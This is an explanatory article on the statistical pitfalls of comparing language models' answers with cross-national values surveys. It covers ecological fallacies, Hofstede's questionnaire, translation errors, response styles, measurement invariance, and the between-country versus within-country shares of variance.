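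Tests with known answers support their caution. Kuriwaki and McCartan tried several methods, including King's, on data that showed how groups had actually voted. All the methods tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote and to underestimate how many people split their vote between parties. An earlier study, *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (2020), relaxed some of the assumptions and returned to giving ranges instead of single estimates. Its tests used 8,430 data sets with known answers, while previous researchers had only about a dozen.

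The assumption that a group's behaviour is unrelated to its size is especially doubtful for countries. It implies that graduates in countries with many graduates hold the same views, on average, as graduates in countries with few. But Schwartz and other defenders of country averages argue that a society's institutions influence everyone in it. If they are right, graduates in different countries should differ, and King's basic method would give biased estimates.

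Election researchers need ecological inference methods because ballots are secret. Researchers who study values usually don't, because the main academic surveys release individual answers. GlobalOpinionQA keeps only country percentages, so a researcher who starts from it has to go back to the original survey files for the individual answers.

### One model and Hofstede's questionnaire

Some studies of language models use Hofstede's dimensions of national culture instead of individual survey questions. In a 2014 lecture, Hofstede described how he found the first four. He had inherited more than 100,000 questionnaires completed by IBM employees in 40 nations, and gradually learned to analyse country averages instead of individual scores. He called the dimensions "ecological" because each consists of questions whose country averages rise and fall together.

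The current version of his questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, has 24 questions with five answer options each and covers six dimensions. Four questions go into each dimension. For individualism, they ask how important it is to have time for one's personal life, interesting work, a secure job and a job that family and friends respect. An answer of 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance". The formula uses a country's average answers:

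individualism = 35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work) + constant

A country scores high if its people, on average, value personal time and interesting work more than security and respect. The constant shifts all the scores by the same amount so that they fall between about 0 and 100.

The formula can be applied to one person's answers, but the result is hard to interpret. If one respondent in a sample of 1,000 changes an answer by one step, the country's score changes by 0.035 points, whereas the same change moves a single person's score by 35 points. Before the constant is added, individual scores can range from −280 to 280.

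More importantly, the four questions are grouped together because their answers vary together across countries, as with the questions behind the cultural map. They may not measure the same thing in individuals. A Dutch employee who cares a lot about personal time may care just as much about job security. A researcher could develop an individualism scale for individuals, as the study of 44,000 people mentioned earlier tried to do for two dimensions, but would have to show that it works at that level.

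*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) reports that Hofstede answered critics by stressing that his model was suitable only for nations, not individuals. When the psychologist Michael Bond presented an analysis of individual students' values in 1980, Hofstede suggested repeating it with country averages. Bond did so and found four dimensions that each correlated with one of Hofstede's.

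Hofstede also stressed that the people surveyed in different countries should be similar in other respects, as the IBM employees were. It is unclear what a matching sample would be for a language model.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asked ten models all 24 of Hofstede's questions and 39 from the World Values Survey, in 11 languages. It asked each question 12 times in each condition, but the repeated replies did not resemble a sample of people. On average, 87% of a model's replies to a question were identical to its most common reply. Averaging them therefore gives a result close to that single reply, and a dimension score can still jump by dozens of points when the most common reply changes.

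Hofstede's published country scores include constants whose values he did not report, so researchers cannot compare a model's absolute score with a country's. The questionnaire's instructions recommend choosing a constant that brings all the scores into the range from 0 to 100, but the models' scores were spread too widely for any single constant to do this.

The researchers set the constant to zero and instead used correlations to check whether the models' scores rose and fell across country prompts in the same way as the scores of real countries. This is a better use of the questionnaire because it compares two patterns of differences between countries, and the constant does not affect a correlation. The method still assumes that the four questions of a dimension belong together in a model's answers as they do in country averages.

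Some of the questions also make little sense for a model, such as how healthy it is and how often it feels nervous or tense. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that models often give no direct answer to these, and that Zhong and colleagues (2024) filled the gaps with a neutral 3. Both questions count towards Hofstede's dimension of uncertainty avoidance, a society's discomfort with ambiguity. The formula subtracts one answer from the other, so entering a 3 for both makes half of the formula zero, whatever the model's values are.

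### Comparing a model with groups in one country

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) is an early study of the kind that critics of country averages favour. It compares the answers of nine language models with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States, using about 1,500 questions from Pew's American opinion polls on topics from abortion to automation. The resulting data set is called OpinionQA.

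On average, the models' opinions differed from those of the groups about as much as Democrats' opinions differ from Republicans' on climate change. Some models trained with human feedback leaned left. The models' answers were especially unlike those of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

Santurkar and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as a member of a particular group. The prompt either included an answer to an earlier question about the respondent's background, gave a short biography, or told the model to pretend to belong to the group. This usually brought a model's answers only slightly closer to the group's, and the models still represented some groups better than others.

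A comparison between countries would have missed most of this. Atari and colleagues found that a GPT model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, among other countries. A model can be closer to the American average than to any other country's and still be far from the views of older or religious Americans. Santurkar and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are better evidence for the value of the method than for the opinions of current models.

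Demographic groups have averages too, so the same problems can recur on a smaller scale. Widowed people are usually old, for example, so a model's answers may differ from theirs because of their age rather than the loss of a spouse. This would be another composition effect. Researchers could compare widowed and married people of the same age, but the groups soon become small. In a survey of 1,000 people that includes 100 graduates, the estimated share of graduates who agree with a statement has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. If only 15 of those graduates are over 65, the standard error for them can reach 13 points.

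Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to the use of survey statistics, both in a study that uses Hofstede's dimensions and in one that groups respondents by education and social class. In their view, what people consider part of their culture often has nothing to do with such divisions. For example, Portuguese people can love fado, a traditional style of music, whatever their level of schooling.

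Branco and colleagues instead wrote 327 factual questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. This is a reasonable test of a model's knowledge of Portuguese culture, but it doesn't measure whose views the model reflects on issues like divorce or abortion, where people who share a culture may disagree.

They also argue that the survey approach implies a model can fit at most one culture. This is a fair criticism of studies that test only default answers, but specifying a country in the prompt can change the answers. In their own results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answered 36% of the Portuguese questions correctly by default and 78% when a prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context.

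### Claims that are only about countries

Inglehart and Welzel's reply to their critics showed that defenders of country averages can accept everything in Robinson's article. The correlation of −0.526 correctly described the states. An official deciding which states needed more schools would have wanted each state's illiteracy rate, and would have been wrong to look for states with many immigrants.

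The individualistic fallacy is to assume that what holds for individuals also holds for groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* argues that decades of warnings about the ecological fallacy have led epidemiologists to regard findings about individuals as inherently more truthful than findings about groups. Researchers who study language models could make the same mistake. Even if a model's answers resemble those of graduates in every country, the countries with the most graduates may not be the ones whose average answers are closest to the model's.

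A claim that is only about countries commits no ecological fallacy. Tao and colleagues compared GPT models with country averages and wrote that the models were "most aligned with the cultural values of countries in the Anglosphere and Protestant Europe". This wording matches their evidence because it refers to countries. "GPT thinks like a Finn" would not match it, because that is a claim about individuals.

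AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) concluded that models were more aligned with "subjects from the US survey" than with Egyptian ones. They had data to support this claim about people, because they described respondents' age, sex, education and other characteristics to the models and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. But the models were answering on behalf of the people described, so the finding is that they imitated Americans better than Egyptians, which is different from sharing Americans' views.

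Wording can also shift when one study summarises another. *LLMs and Cultural Values* says an Anthropic study found that a model aligned most with "humans from" the United States, Canada, Australia and several other countries. If the human data consisted of national percentages, as in Anthropic's GlobalOpinionQA, "the publics of" these countries would be more accurate. The conclusions of *LLMs and Cultural Values* refer to the "predominant values" of countries, but the paper relies on averages, and in a sharply divided country the average may be an answer that hardly anyone gives. The paper does acknowledge that people in a country may not share values and calls its equation of country with culture "a gross simplification".

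Taras and colleagues observed a similar habit in management research. Authors who used Hofstede's scores began to write "national culture" instead of "culture" and to add a paragraph about limitations, but kept using the scores as before. More careful wording helps only if the conclusions also change. A developer might read that a model is far from Jordan's average and conclude that it will suit Jordanian users badly. That is a claim about those users, so the developer needs evidence about how their answers vary.

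## The case that answers from different countries are not on one scale

Whether researchers compare a model with country averages or with individual people, they assume that the same answer expresses the same opinion everywhere. Suppose a 7 from a Japanese respondent and an 8 from a Chilean one express equal tolerance of divorce. A model that answers 8 then looks more Chilean than Japanese, even though the two respondents have the same opinion. Survey methodologists have found several possible causes of such mismatches, including faulty translations and national habits of using answer scales. Many of them think researchers should not compare two countries' averages until a statistical test has shown that the questions work the same way in both.

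### Questions that changed in translation

In 2001, 99% of the World Values Survey's respondents in Vietnam appeared to favour military rule. The English question was about "having the army rule", but the sociologist Charles Kurzman wrote in Good Authority that the Vietnamese version used a phrase that means "the role of the military". Respondents who answered "very good" may simply have approved of what the army does. In 2006, about a third were in favour. Kurzman could not find the later Vietnamese questionnaire but thinks its translation was probably more accurate.

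A question about a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections had also become "the role of a leader" in the 2001 version. Approval fell from 99% to 9% by 2006. Kurzman compared the wording of the army question in several other countries:

| Country | Earlier wording, in English | In favour | Later wording, in English | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran (2000 and 2007) | Strong government | 83% | Military government | 33% |
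| Albania (1998 and 2002) | Having military rules | 83% | Having a military regime | 13% |
| Indonesia (2001 and 2006) | Having clear rules concerning the armed forces | 96% | Having rules concerning the armed forces | 95% |
| Jordan (2001 and 2007) | Army rule | 59% | Army rule | 74% |

The percentages for Iran and Albania are approximate. Of these countries, only Jordan had an accurate translation both times, so it is the strongest candidate for the country most favourable to military rule. In Pakistan, approval fell from 40% in 1997 to 4% in 2001. Kurzman could not find the Pakistani questionnaires online, and the fall could be due to a new translation or to the military coup of 1999.

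Kurzman looked for extreme percentages and improbable jumps. This works well for finding gross mistakes, but it would have missed a translation that moved an average by half a point. Translation mistakes matter for language models because researchers often give the model the English questionnaire, as Liu and colleagues did. If a translation is wrong, the model and the country's respondents have answered different questions.

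Sometimes a survey's own instructions lead countries to ask different questions. A note in the master questionnaire for the fifth wave of the World Values Survey instructed survey teams in Islamic societies to ask how often people pray instead of how often they attend services. Rudnev (2016), in *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, checked ten countries and found that only Morocco and Malaysia clearly did so. Most of the others asked about attendance, yet the international data file has a single variable for both questions. Rudnev relied on machine translation, so some details may be wrong.

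Survey organisations try to prevent these faults with team translation. In the European Social Survey's procedure, two translators work independently, then meet a reviewer to compare their drafts. An adjudicator settles the remaining disagreements, and the team tests the questionnaire on a small group and documents its decisions. A second translator might well have noticed that "role" had replaced "rule". Other mistakes are easier to miss. The University of Michigan's *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)* warns of words that look alike in two languages but do not always have the same meaning, such as "intimate" and the German "intim".

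Some words have no clearly right translation. Kurzman describes Jon Mellon's work on a question about a society in which ideas count more than money. The Polish and Russian versions say "ideals", and the Chinese version uses a word that usually means "spirit". These words have different associations from "ideas", but they may express the intended contrast with money better than a literal translation.

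Even a good translation can affect how people answer. Researchers can test this by giving people from the same country a questionnaire in either English or their own language. Harzing, a management researcher, found in 2006 that people chose the middle of the scale more often in English and the ends more often in their own language. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) also describes a 2009 study in which countries differed very slightly less when people answered in English. The reduction was statistically significant in only a quarter of the comparisons. For people who know English well enough to take part, the choice of language therefore seems to matter much less than a mistake like the one in Vietnam.

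### National habits of answering

A response style is a habit of using an answer scale the same way whatever the question. People with an acquiescent style tend to agree with statements, people with an extreme style choose the ends of the scale, and people with a middle style avoid the ends.

Harzing's 2006 study found large differences between 26 countries in how people use rating scales. Japanese respondents were the least likely to agree, the most likely to disagree and the most likely to choose the middle. People in Northern and Western Europe agreed less readily than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong chose the middle more often than those in India and Malaysia. Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between Malays and respondents in China, so response styles can also differ within a country.

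Even a modest habit can determine which country a model seems to resemble. Suppose that people in two countries have the same average opinion of a statement, 3.0 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but that habitual agreement adds 0.4 points in country B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True average opinion | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Effect of habitual agreement | 0 | +0.4 |
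| Average in the survey | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Distance from a model that answers 3.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A ranking would place the model closest to B, but its opinion is equally close to both countries in either of two cases. If the model has no habit of agreeing, its opinion is 3.4, which is 0.4 points from both countries. If it agrees as readily as people in B do, its opinion is 3.0, which matches both.

An extreme response style also changes the spread of the answers, so switching from averages to individuals does not solve the problem. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people lean towards a statement and 40% lean against it. If people in the first country answer 4 or 2, the average is 3.2 and the within-country variance is 0.96. If people in the second answer 5 or 1, the average is 3.4 and the variance is 3.84. The second country looks four times as divided, although both countries split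 60 to 40.

A response style is difficult to measure separately from opinions. In 2004, the psychologist Peter Smith estimated acquiescence, or habitual agreement, from seven international surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. He added up each nation's average answers to unrelated questions, according to Smith, Vignoles and colleagues in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*. If a nation scores high on everything, habitual agreement is a likely reason. Estimates from different surveys correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the questions and samples differed. The exception was a survey in which people described how others in their society behave. None of the seven surveys included reversed statements, so the estimates may also contain some real agreement.

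Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, had statements worded in both directions. They used the International Social Survey Programme, another large academic survey, and calculated this index for each person:

acquiescence = (net agreement with positive statements + net agreement with negative statements) ÷ 2

Net agreement is the share of statements a person agrees with minus the share they disagree with. Someone who agrees with everything, including statements that contradict each other, scores 1. Someone with a consistent opinion agrees with the statements on one side and disagrees with those on the other, so the two shares cancel out.

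Across 16 countries, nationality accounted for an average of 12% of the variation in acquiescence and 11% of the variation in extreme answering. For acquiescence, the share ranged from 4% on the role of government to 23% on family life. A researcher therefore cannot simply measure a country's level of acquiescence on one topic and subtract it from answers on another.

Even twelve percent can matter, because a habit that people in a country share stays in the average however large the sample is, as a translation error does.

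Other evidence suggests that acquiescence has only a small effect. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, collected national averages on 18 measures, including anxiety, self-esteem and commitment to an employer. If people in some nations agree with everything, those nations should score high on all the measures. The average correlation between the measures was only 0.096, but clearly above zero. This may understate the effect, because some scales, such as the self-esteem scale, contain reversed statements that cancel out habitual agreement. Real relationships between the measures could also hide it, since anxious people tend to have lower self-esteem.

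He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues (2014), in *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys*, combined nine indices of acquiescence from large surveys. A country's acquiescence correlated at −0.71 with its score on the traditional to secular-rational axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, so people in more secular countries agreed less readily. The correlation was still −0.59 after controlling for human development. Acquiescence's correlation with self-expression values was close to zero.

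This does not show that habitual agreement (acquiescence) distorts the map, because most of the map's ten questions do not ask whether people agree with a statement. Another possible explanation is that traditional societies encourage both religious belief and polite agreement. Smith argued in 2004 that acquiescence has cultural meaning and that researchers should study it rather than remove it.

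But a habit of answering can be part of a culture and still misrepresent people's opinions. In a marketing study cited by He and colleagues, Southern Europeans reported liking products more, and being more willing to buy them, than Western Europeans did, but actual purchases did not show a corresponding difference. A researcher who wants to know what people in a country think of divorce has a similar reason to separate their opinions from their politeness.

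### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People's answers also depend on whom they compare themselves with. When respondents say how much they value tradition, they may be comparing themselves with other people in their own country. If everyone in a country is very traditional, an ordinary person there may choose the middle of the scale, and so may an ordinary person in a much less traditional country. This reference-group effect can hide real differences between countries.

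Heine, Lehman, Peng and Greenholtz (2002) demonstrated the effect in a series of studies. Experts on the cultures involved agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but the usual comparisons of questionnaire answers did not show this. The expected differences grew when the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different countries, presumably because those in the same country compared themselves with similar people.

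The effect should be strongest when people describe themselves. A question about whether divorce is justifiable does not ask for a comparison with others, but a person's idea of what counts as a strict answer may still depend on local opinion. It is unclear who the reference group would be for a language model. Tao and colleagues told GPT models to answer as "an average human being", which may have suggested the whole world as a standard, whereas most survey respondents probably think of people nearby.

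### Corrections and what they cost

The most direct way to correct for habitual agreement is to include reversed questions. In country B from the earlier example, people's true average is 3.0 for both a statement and its opposite, but the habit raises both averages to 3.4. Reversing the scale for the opposite statement changes its 3.4 to 2.6, and the average of 3.4 and 2.6 is the correct 3.0. Reversed questions make the questionnaire longer, however, and negative statements can be hard to understand or translate. The correction also works only if the habit affects both statements equally, and it does not correct for an extreme style.

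A researcher who has only existing data can centre each person's answers by subtracting that person's average over the whole questionnaire. Suppose this average is 3.0 in country A and 3.4 in country B. After centring, both countries score 0 on the statement in the example. The researcher must also centre the model's answers. If the model answers 3.4 to this statement but averages 3.0 over the questionnaire, it scores 0.4 and is equally far from both countries.

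Schwartz recommends centring for his value surveys because people can differ in which values matter most to them, but one person cannot have more values than another. This reasoning is less convincing for a list of moral questions, because if people in B really are more tolerant of divorce, abortion and everything else on the list, centring removes that difference along with any difference in response style.

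Centring is also only partly effective. Using Schwartz's survey in 73 countries, He and colleagues tested a version that subtracts one figure for the whole country. The share of variation in value scores that acquiescence could explain fell from 18.9% to 10.5%, but the share that socially desirable answering (giving answers that others will approve of) could explain rose from 10.0% to 13.9%.

Changing the answer format is another option. In Harzing's 2009 study, using a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one reduced middle and extreme answering but did little about differences in agreeing and disagreeing. Asking people to rank the options removed all of these differences. The cultural map's postmaterialism index already uses a similar method. However, rankings show only order, so people in two countries can rank honesty above wealth even if those in one country care far more about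 both.

The European Social Survey's version of Schwartz's questionnaire describes a person and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues tested this type of format in 55 cultural groups from 33 nations. They found that people still tended to agree readily, most of all in cultures that value self-reliance and consistency. With ordinary agree–disagree questions, this tendency was strongest in cultures that value harmony and similarity to others.

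Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, can correct for both response styles and reference groups. Respondents rate their own position and then, on the same scale, the positions of several fictional people. If people in country B rate the same fictional person 0.4 points higher than people in country A do, the researcher can subtract 0.4 points from country B's self-ratings. In a comparison of China and Mexico, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexicans did, and the correction reversed the order.

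Vignettes take up interview time, and researchers cannot add them to a finished survey. The correction also assumes that respondents in every country understand the stories in the same way and judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the fictional people. Translation errors or modesty could violate either assumption.

### What measurement invariance requires

Measurement invariance is the condition that a set of questions measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, explain it with three statements about immigrants: that the country should welcome them, support them when they arrive and encourage them to come. The standard test assumes that one underlying attitude influences all three answers:

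answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is the number of points by which an answer changes when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose attitude is zero. Each question has its own loading and intercept, and these may differ between countries. In a country's average, the random errors cancel out:

average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude

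Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the attitude | No scores yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as the one between age and the attitude |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages |

The Celsius and Kelvin scales illustrate the difference between the last two levels. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is also a rise of 10 kelvins, but a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 293 kelvins. If one place reports in Celsius and another in kelvins, someone who knows only that the units are equal can compare changes in temperature but cannot tell which place is warmer.

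The two countries in the earlier example have the same problem. Suppose the loading is 1 in both, and the intercept is 0 in A and 0.4 in B. If the average attitude is 3.0 in each country, the average answers are 3.0 in A and 3.4 in B. The averages differ only because the intercepts differ, so they misleadingly suggest a difference in attitude.

To test for invariance, researchers first let the loadings and intercepts vary between countries. They then require the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts, and check each time how much worse the equations fit the data. They commonly reject invariance if a standard measure of fit falls by more than 0.01. Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, notes that this cutoff comes from simulations with only two groups, and that other researchers have proposed 0.02 for comparisons of many countries.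 Whether a questionnaire passes can therefore depend on which cutoff researchers use.

The test also has two limits that matter for comparisons with language models. It requires several questions about one attitude, so it cannot check an attitude to divorce that is measured with only one question. It can also miss a habit that shifts the answers to every question equally. If people in B add 0.4 points to all three answers about immigrants and the loadings are equal, the equations fit just as well with a higher average attitude in B. The questionnaire then passes the test even though the comparison is wrong.

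Reversed questions would reveal acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say, but acquiescence might then cause the test of measurement invariance to fail. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) recommends adding acquiescence to the equations when it is the only cause of the failure, instead of concluding that the questions are not comparable.

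### Which surveys pass the test

The World Values Survey often does badly on these tests. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested its self-expression index, which comes from the same research as the horizontal axis of the cultural map. Sokolov lists their study among several that found the survey's measures are often not comparable across countries. Rudnev, in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes an earlier attempt with Hermann Dülmer to test the same index, in which the countries differed so much that the calculations did not reach a solution.

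Schwartz's short questionnaire in the European Social Survey has done better. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) found equal loadings across 20 countries after combining some of his ten values into broader ones, so researchers can compare how values relate to age or education in different countries. But the intercepts were equal only within smaller sets of countries, so researchers cannot use even this questionnaire to rank all the countries by their averages. In later rounds of the survey, countries that shared a language met the conditions better than countries that did not, which suggests that translation causes part of the problem.

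Averages can still be useful when the questions fail the strict test. Sokolov describes methods that tolerate small differences between countries, or that require only about half the questions to work the same way everywhere. One of them, alignment, searches for the set of averages that leaves most loadings and intercepts nearly equal. Sokolov applied it to questions about support for liberal democracy in 60 countries. The standard test did not justify comparing the averages, but alignment produced reasonably precise estimates. A second set of questions, about authoritarian ideas of democracy, failed even at the configural level.

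### The dispute over failed tests

Welzel and Inglehart, two of the researchers behind the cultural map, reject this way of testing. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), they argue that the answers in an index don't have to correlate among individuals as long as the country averages correlate strongly with other national characteristics. They want researchers to judge an index mainly by those country-level correlations.

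Welzel and Inglehart's view depends on treating their values index more like a formative measure than a reflective one. In a reflective measure, an underlying attitude causes the answers, much as an infection causes both fever and a cough, so the answers should correlate. A formative measure is defined by its parts. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income, education and life expectancy, and would still make sense if they did not correlate. In Rudnev (2016), *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel explains that two countries can reach the same total through different answers. If equal totals have the same consequences, he considers the different combinations interchangeable.

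Rudnev objects that such a score is ambiguous. A middling value could mean that people tolerate homosexuality, that they want children to be independent, or that they moderately support both.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue mathematically in *Non-invariance?* that questionnaires often fail invariance tests because answer scales have ends, not because people understand the questions differently. When a country's average is close to an end of the scale, most people there give the same answer, which limits how strongly answers to two questions can correlate.

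Two yes-or-no questions can illustrate the effect. Suppose that 5% of people in a country accept abortion and 50% accept divorce, and that everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The correlation between the two answers is only 0.23, although no one's answers conflict. In another country, where the same half of the population accepts both, the correlation is 1. A test based on correlations would find a large difference between the countries, even though people in both may understand the questions in the same way.

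In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that the argument is conceptually and statistically wrong. They object first that Welzel and colleagues give too few theoretical reasons for treating values as formative and do not discuss how this makes an index harder to validate.

They also point out that some versions of the test are designed for answers in ordered categories. These assume that people have a continuous attitude and say yes once it passes a threshold. In the abortion example, the threshold for accepting abortion would be higher than the one for divorce, and the estimated correlation between the underlying attitudes would be very high. This answers much of the mathematical argument. It helps less if almost everyone in a country gives the same answer, because the few who differ provide little information about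 how the questions are related.

Third, Meuleman and colleagues argue that an index's relationships with other national characteristics cannot show that it is comparable across countries, because interpreting those relationships already requires comparable scores. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, a reply by another team, agrees that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate their assumptions. But it uses simulations, earlier research on response styles and World Values Survey data to argue that bias can also affect the relationships researchers expect to find.

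He and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between acquiescence and human development. Suppose half of the variation in countries' scores on an index came from acquiescence and the other half had nothing to do with development. The scores would still have a correlation of about −0.39 with development (−0.55 × √0.5). A researcher who expected poorer countries to score higher could mistake this correlation for evidence that the index is valid.

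Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restate the defenders' case in *Against the Mainstream*. They say their criticism is aimed mainly at the standard version of the test, and that they have shown both mathematically and with data that this version can fail merely because countries have different averages. They add that these failures did not make their own index, which measures support for freedom and equality, worse at predicting other national characteristics.

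Their argument shows that failing the standard test is weak evidence that people in different countries understand the questions differently, especially when the countries' averages are far apart. But the averages may still not be comparable. The Vietnamese answers about the army, for example, were misleading regardless of what a statistical test would have found.

The relationships between countries' average values and their other characteristics are also too imprecise to justify a detailed ranking. The average correlation of 0.77 between self-expression values and economic development leaves about 40% of the variation between countries unexplained, so several countries could have averages that are too high or too low without weakening the overall relationship much. Such errors may not matter in a study of economic development and values across a hundred countries, but they matter a great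 deal in a ranking like that of Liu and colleagues, where the top two countries are almost tied.

### Evidence that the main patterns are real

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found that people in different countries mostly agreed on which values were most important. They used Schwartz's original survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, his shorter questionnaire in 19 European countries and World Values Survey data from 62 countries. They tested whether response styles and reference groups could explain the agreement, and report ruling out both.

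The reference-group effect was a serious alternative explanation because it makes countries look more alike than they are. The three data sets measure values in different ways, so the result is also harder to attribute to one answer format, particularly since Smith, Vignoles and colleagues found that different formats encourage different answering habits. Fischer also took part in the second reply to Welzel and colleagues, so he does not dismiss the problem of bias in general.

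However, errors that would change a ranking of countries can leave broad agreement about which values matter most unchanged. If a habit of agreeing with survey questions raised every value score in one country by 0.4 points, the order of its values would stay the same, but a model could seem closer to that country than to its neighbour. Fischer and Schwartz's results are therefore better evidence of how widely people share value priorities than of which country's average is closest to a model's answer.

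## How much values differ between countries and within them

Most of the variation in answers to values surveys is among people in the same country. Estimates of the share that is between countries range from about 1% to 23% for values and closely related measures, partly because researchers have measured different things. Even when the share is close to 23%, the answers from different countries overlap a lot.

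### How much two countries can overlap

Suppose the average answer to a ten-point question is 4 in one country and 6 in another, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in both. Each average is 1 point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between the countries is 1. The variance within each country is 2.5 squared, or 6.25. Differences between the countries therefore make up 1 ÷ 7.25, or about 14%, of the total variance.

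A model that answers 6 matches the second country's average exactly and is 2 points from the first country's. But if answers in each country roughly follow a bell curve, only half the people in the second country are within 1.7 points of the model's answer, compared with 38% in the first. If a researcher picked one person at random from each country, the person from the first country would be closer to the model about 41% of the time.

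The overlap changes slowly as the between-country share rises. In each row below, the standard deviation is still 2.5 and the model's answer still equals the second country's average:

| Between-country share | Gap between the averages | People in the first country within 1.7 points of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.0 point | 47% |
| 14% | 2.0 points | 38% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 33% |

Half of the variation would lie between the two countries only if their averages were 5 points apart, such as 3 and 8.

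### Why estimates range from 1% to 23%

One of the lowest estimates of how much values differ between countries comes from Hofstede, whose work did much to popularise national averages. Taras and colleagues report that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers to his IBM questionnaires. His 1980 study gave analyses of variance for eight questions (Wright and Van de Voorde, 2007, in *Multi-Level Issues in International HRM*). Gerhart and Fang reanalysed his data in 2005 and found that country explained between 1% and 7% of the variance in answers to the questions behind his dimensions.

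Hofstede argued that even small shifts in group averages can have "considerable consequences for group behaviour and institutions". This is plausible, since a shift of a few percentage points can decide a referendum on divorce, but it is a claim about a country as a whole. Wright and Van de Voorde point out that a difference between averages can be statistically significant in large samples even if country explains very little of the variance.

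Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's four original dimensions and found a much higher between-country share of the variance, from 16% to 21% depending on the dimension. They concluded that about 80% of the variation in cultural values is within countries. However, each of their data points was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes the differences among people in the same sample, so the between-country share among the individuals in these studies must be lower. For example, suppose the variance among sample averages is 100, of which 20 lies between countries, and the variance among people in the same sample is 400. Country then accounts for 20% of the variance among samples but only 4% (20 ÷ 500) among individuals.

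The figure of 80% also reflects how the studies chose their participants. If every study had surveyed a large random sample of its country's population, averages from the same country would have been nearly identical. They differed considerably, presumably because researchers surveyed different occupations in different decades, using eight families of questionnaires. Taras and colleagues also merged some countries into regions, such as the Arab countries, which hides any differences within those regions. Their result is good evidence that samples from one country can differ widely, but it doesn't measure how much a country's citizens disagree.

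Research suggests that a lawyer in Manhattan may have more work values in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Occupation, grouped into seven categories, explained about half of the variance in power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. For masculinity, Hofstede's term for valuing competition and success over care and quality of life, country explained more of the variance than occupation (18.5% compared with 12.8%). Age and sex explained very little.

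Several national characteristics, including economic freedom and corruption, also appeared to group values better than country did. This is weaker evidence against using countries than it seems. A characteristic that everyone in a country shares can separate people better than country does only if it changes over time or the researchers have merged countries that differ in it, and both were true of this data.

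The highest estimate comes from GLOBE, a study of 17,730 middle managers in 951 organisations and 62 countries. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, reports that country explained 23% of the variance in organisational culture on average, ranging from 9% for loyalty to one's group to 39% for planning for the future. These figures again concern averages, this time of organisations, and managers described how their organisation worked, not what they themselves valued. In an earlier study of 288 organisations in Brazil, India and the United States, Gerhart calculated that country explained only about 1% of the variance in organisational values.

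| Data | What varies | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, India and the United States (Gerhart's calculation) | Values of organisations | 1% |
| Hofstede's data, reanalysed by Gerhart and Fang | Answers of individuals | 1–7% |
| Hofstede's own analysis | Answers of individuals | 4.2% |
| 558 studies (Taras and colleagues) | Average values of samples | 16–21% |
| GLOBE | Average practices of organisations | 23% |

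Question wording can also affect the between-country share. GLOBE measured national culture by asking people to describe their society's values. Gerhart expects people in the same country to disagree less on such questions than on questions about their own values, because they may report what is typical or even stereotypical. A high between-country share would then partly reflect people's shared image of their country.

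Combining several questions into a scale usually raises the share of variance that lies between countries. Suppose 4% of the variance in single answers lies between countries, 36% comes from stable differences among people in the same country, and 60% is specific to the question or the moment. Averaging four questions about the same value reduces the last part from 60 to 15. The total falls from 100 to 55, so the between-country share rises from 4% to about 7% (4 ÷ 55), although nobody's values have changed.

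The share of variance that lies between countries also depends on which countries a survey covers. Suppose it covered only the most secular and the most traditional of Inglehart and Welzel's countries, where 3% and 98% of people say God is very important in their lives. About 90% of the variance in this yes-or-no answer would then lie between the two countries. Adding countries near the middle, where people are divided, would lower that share.

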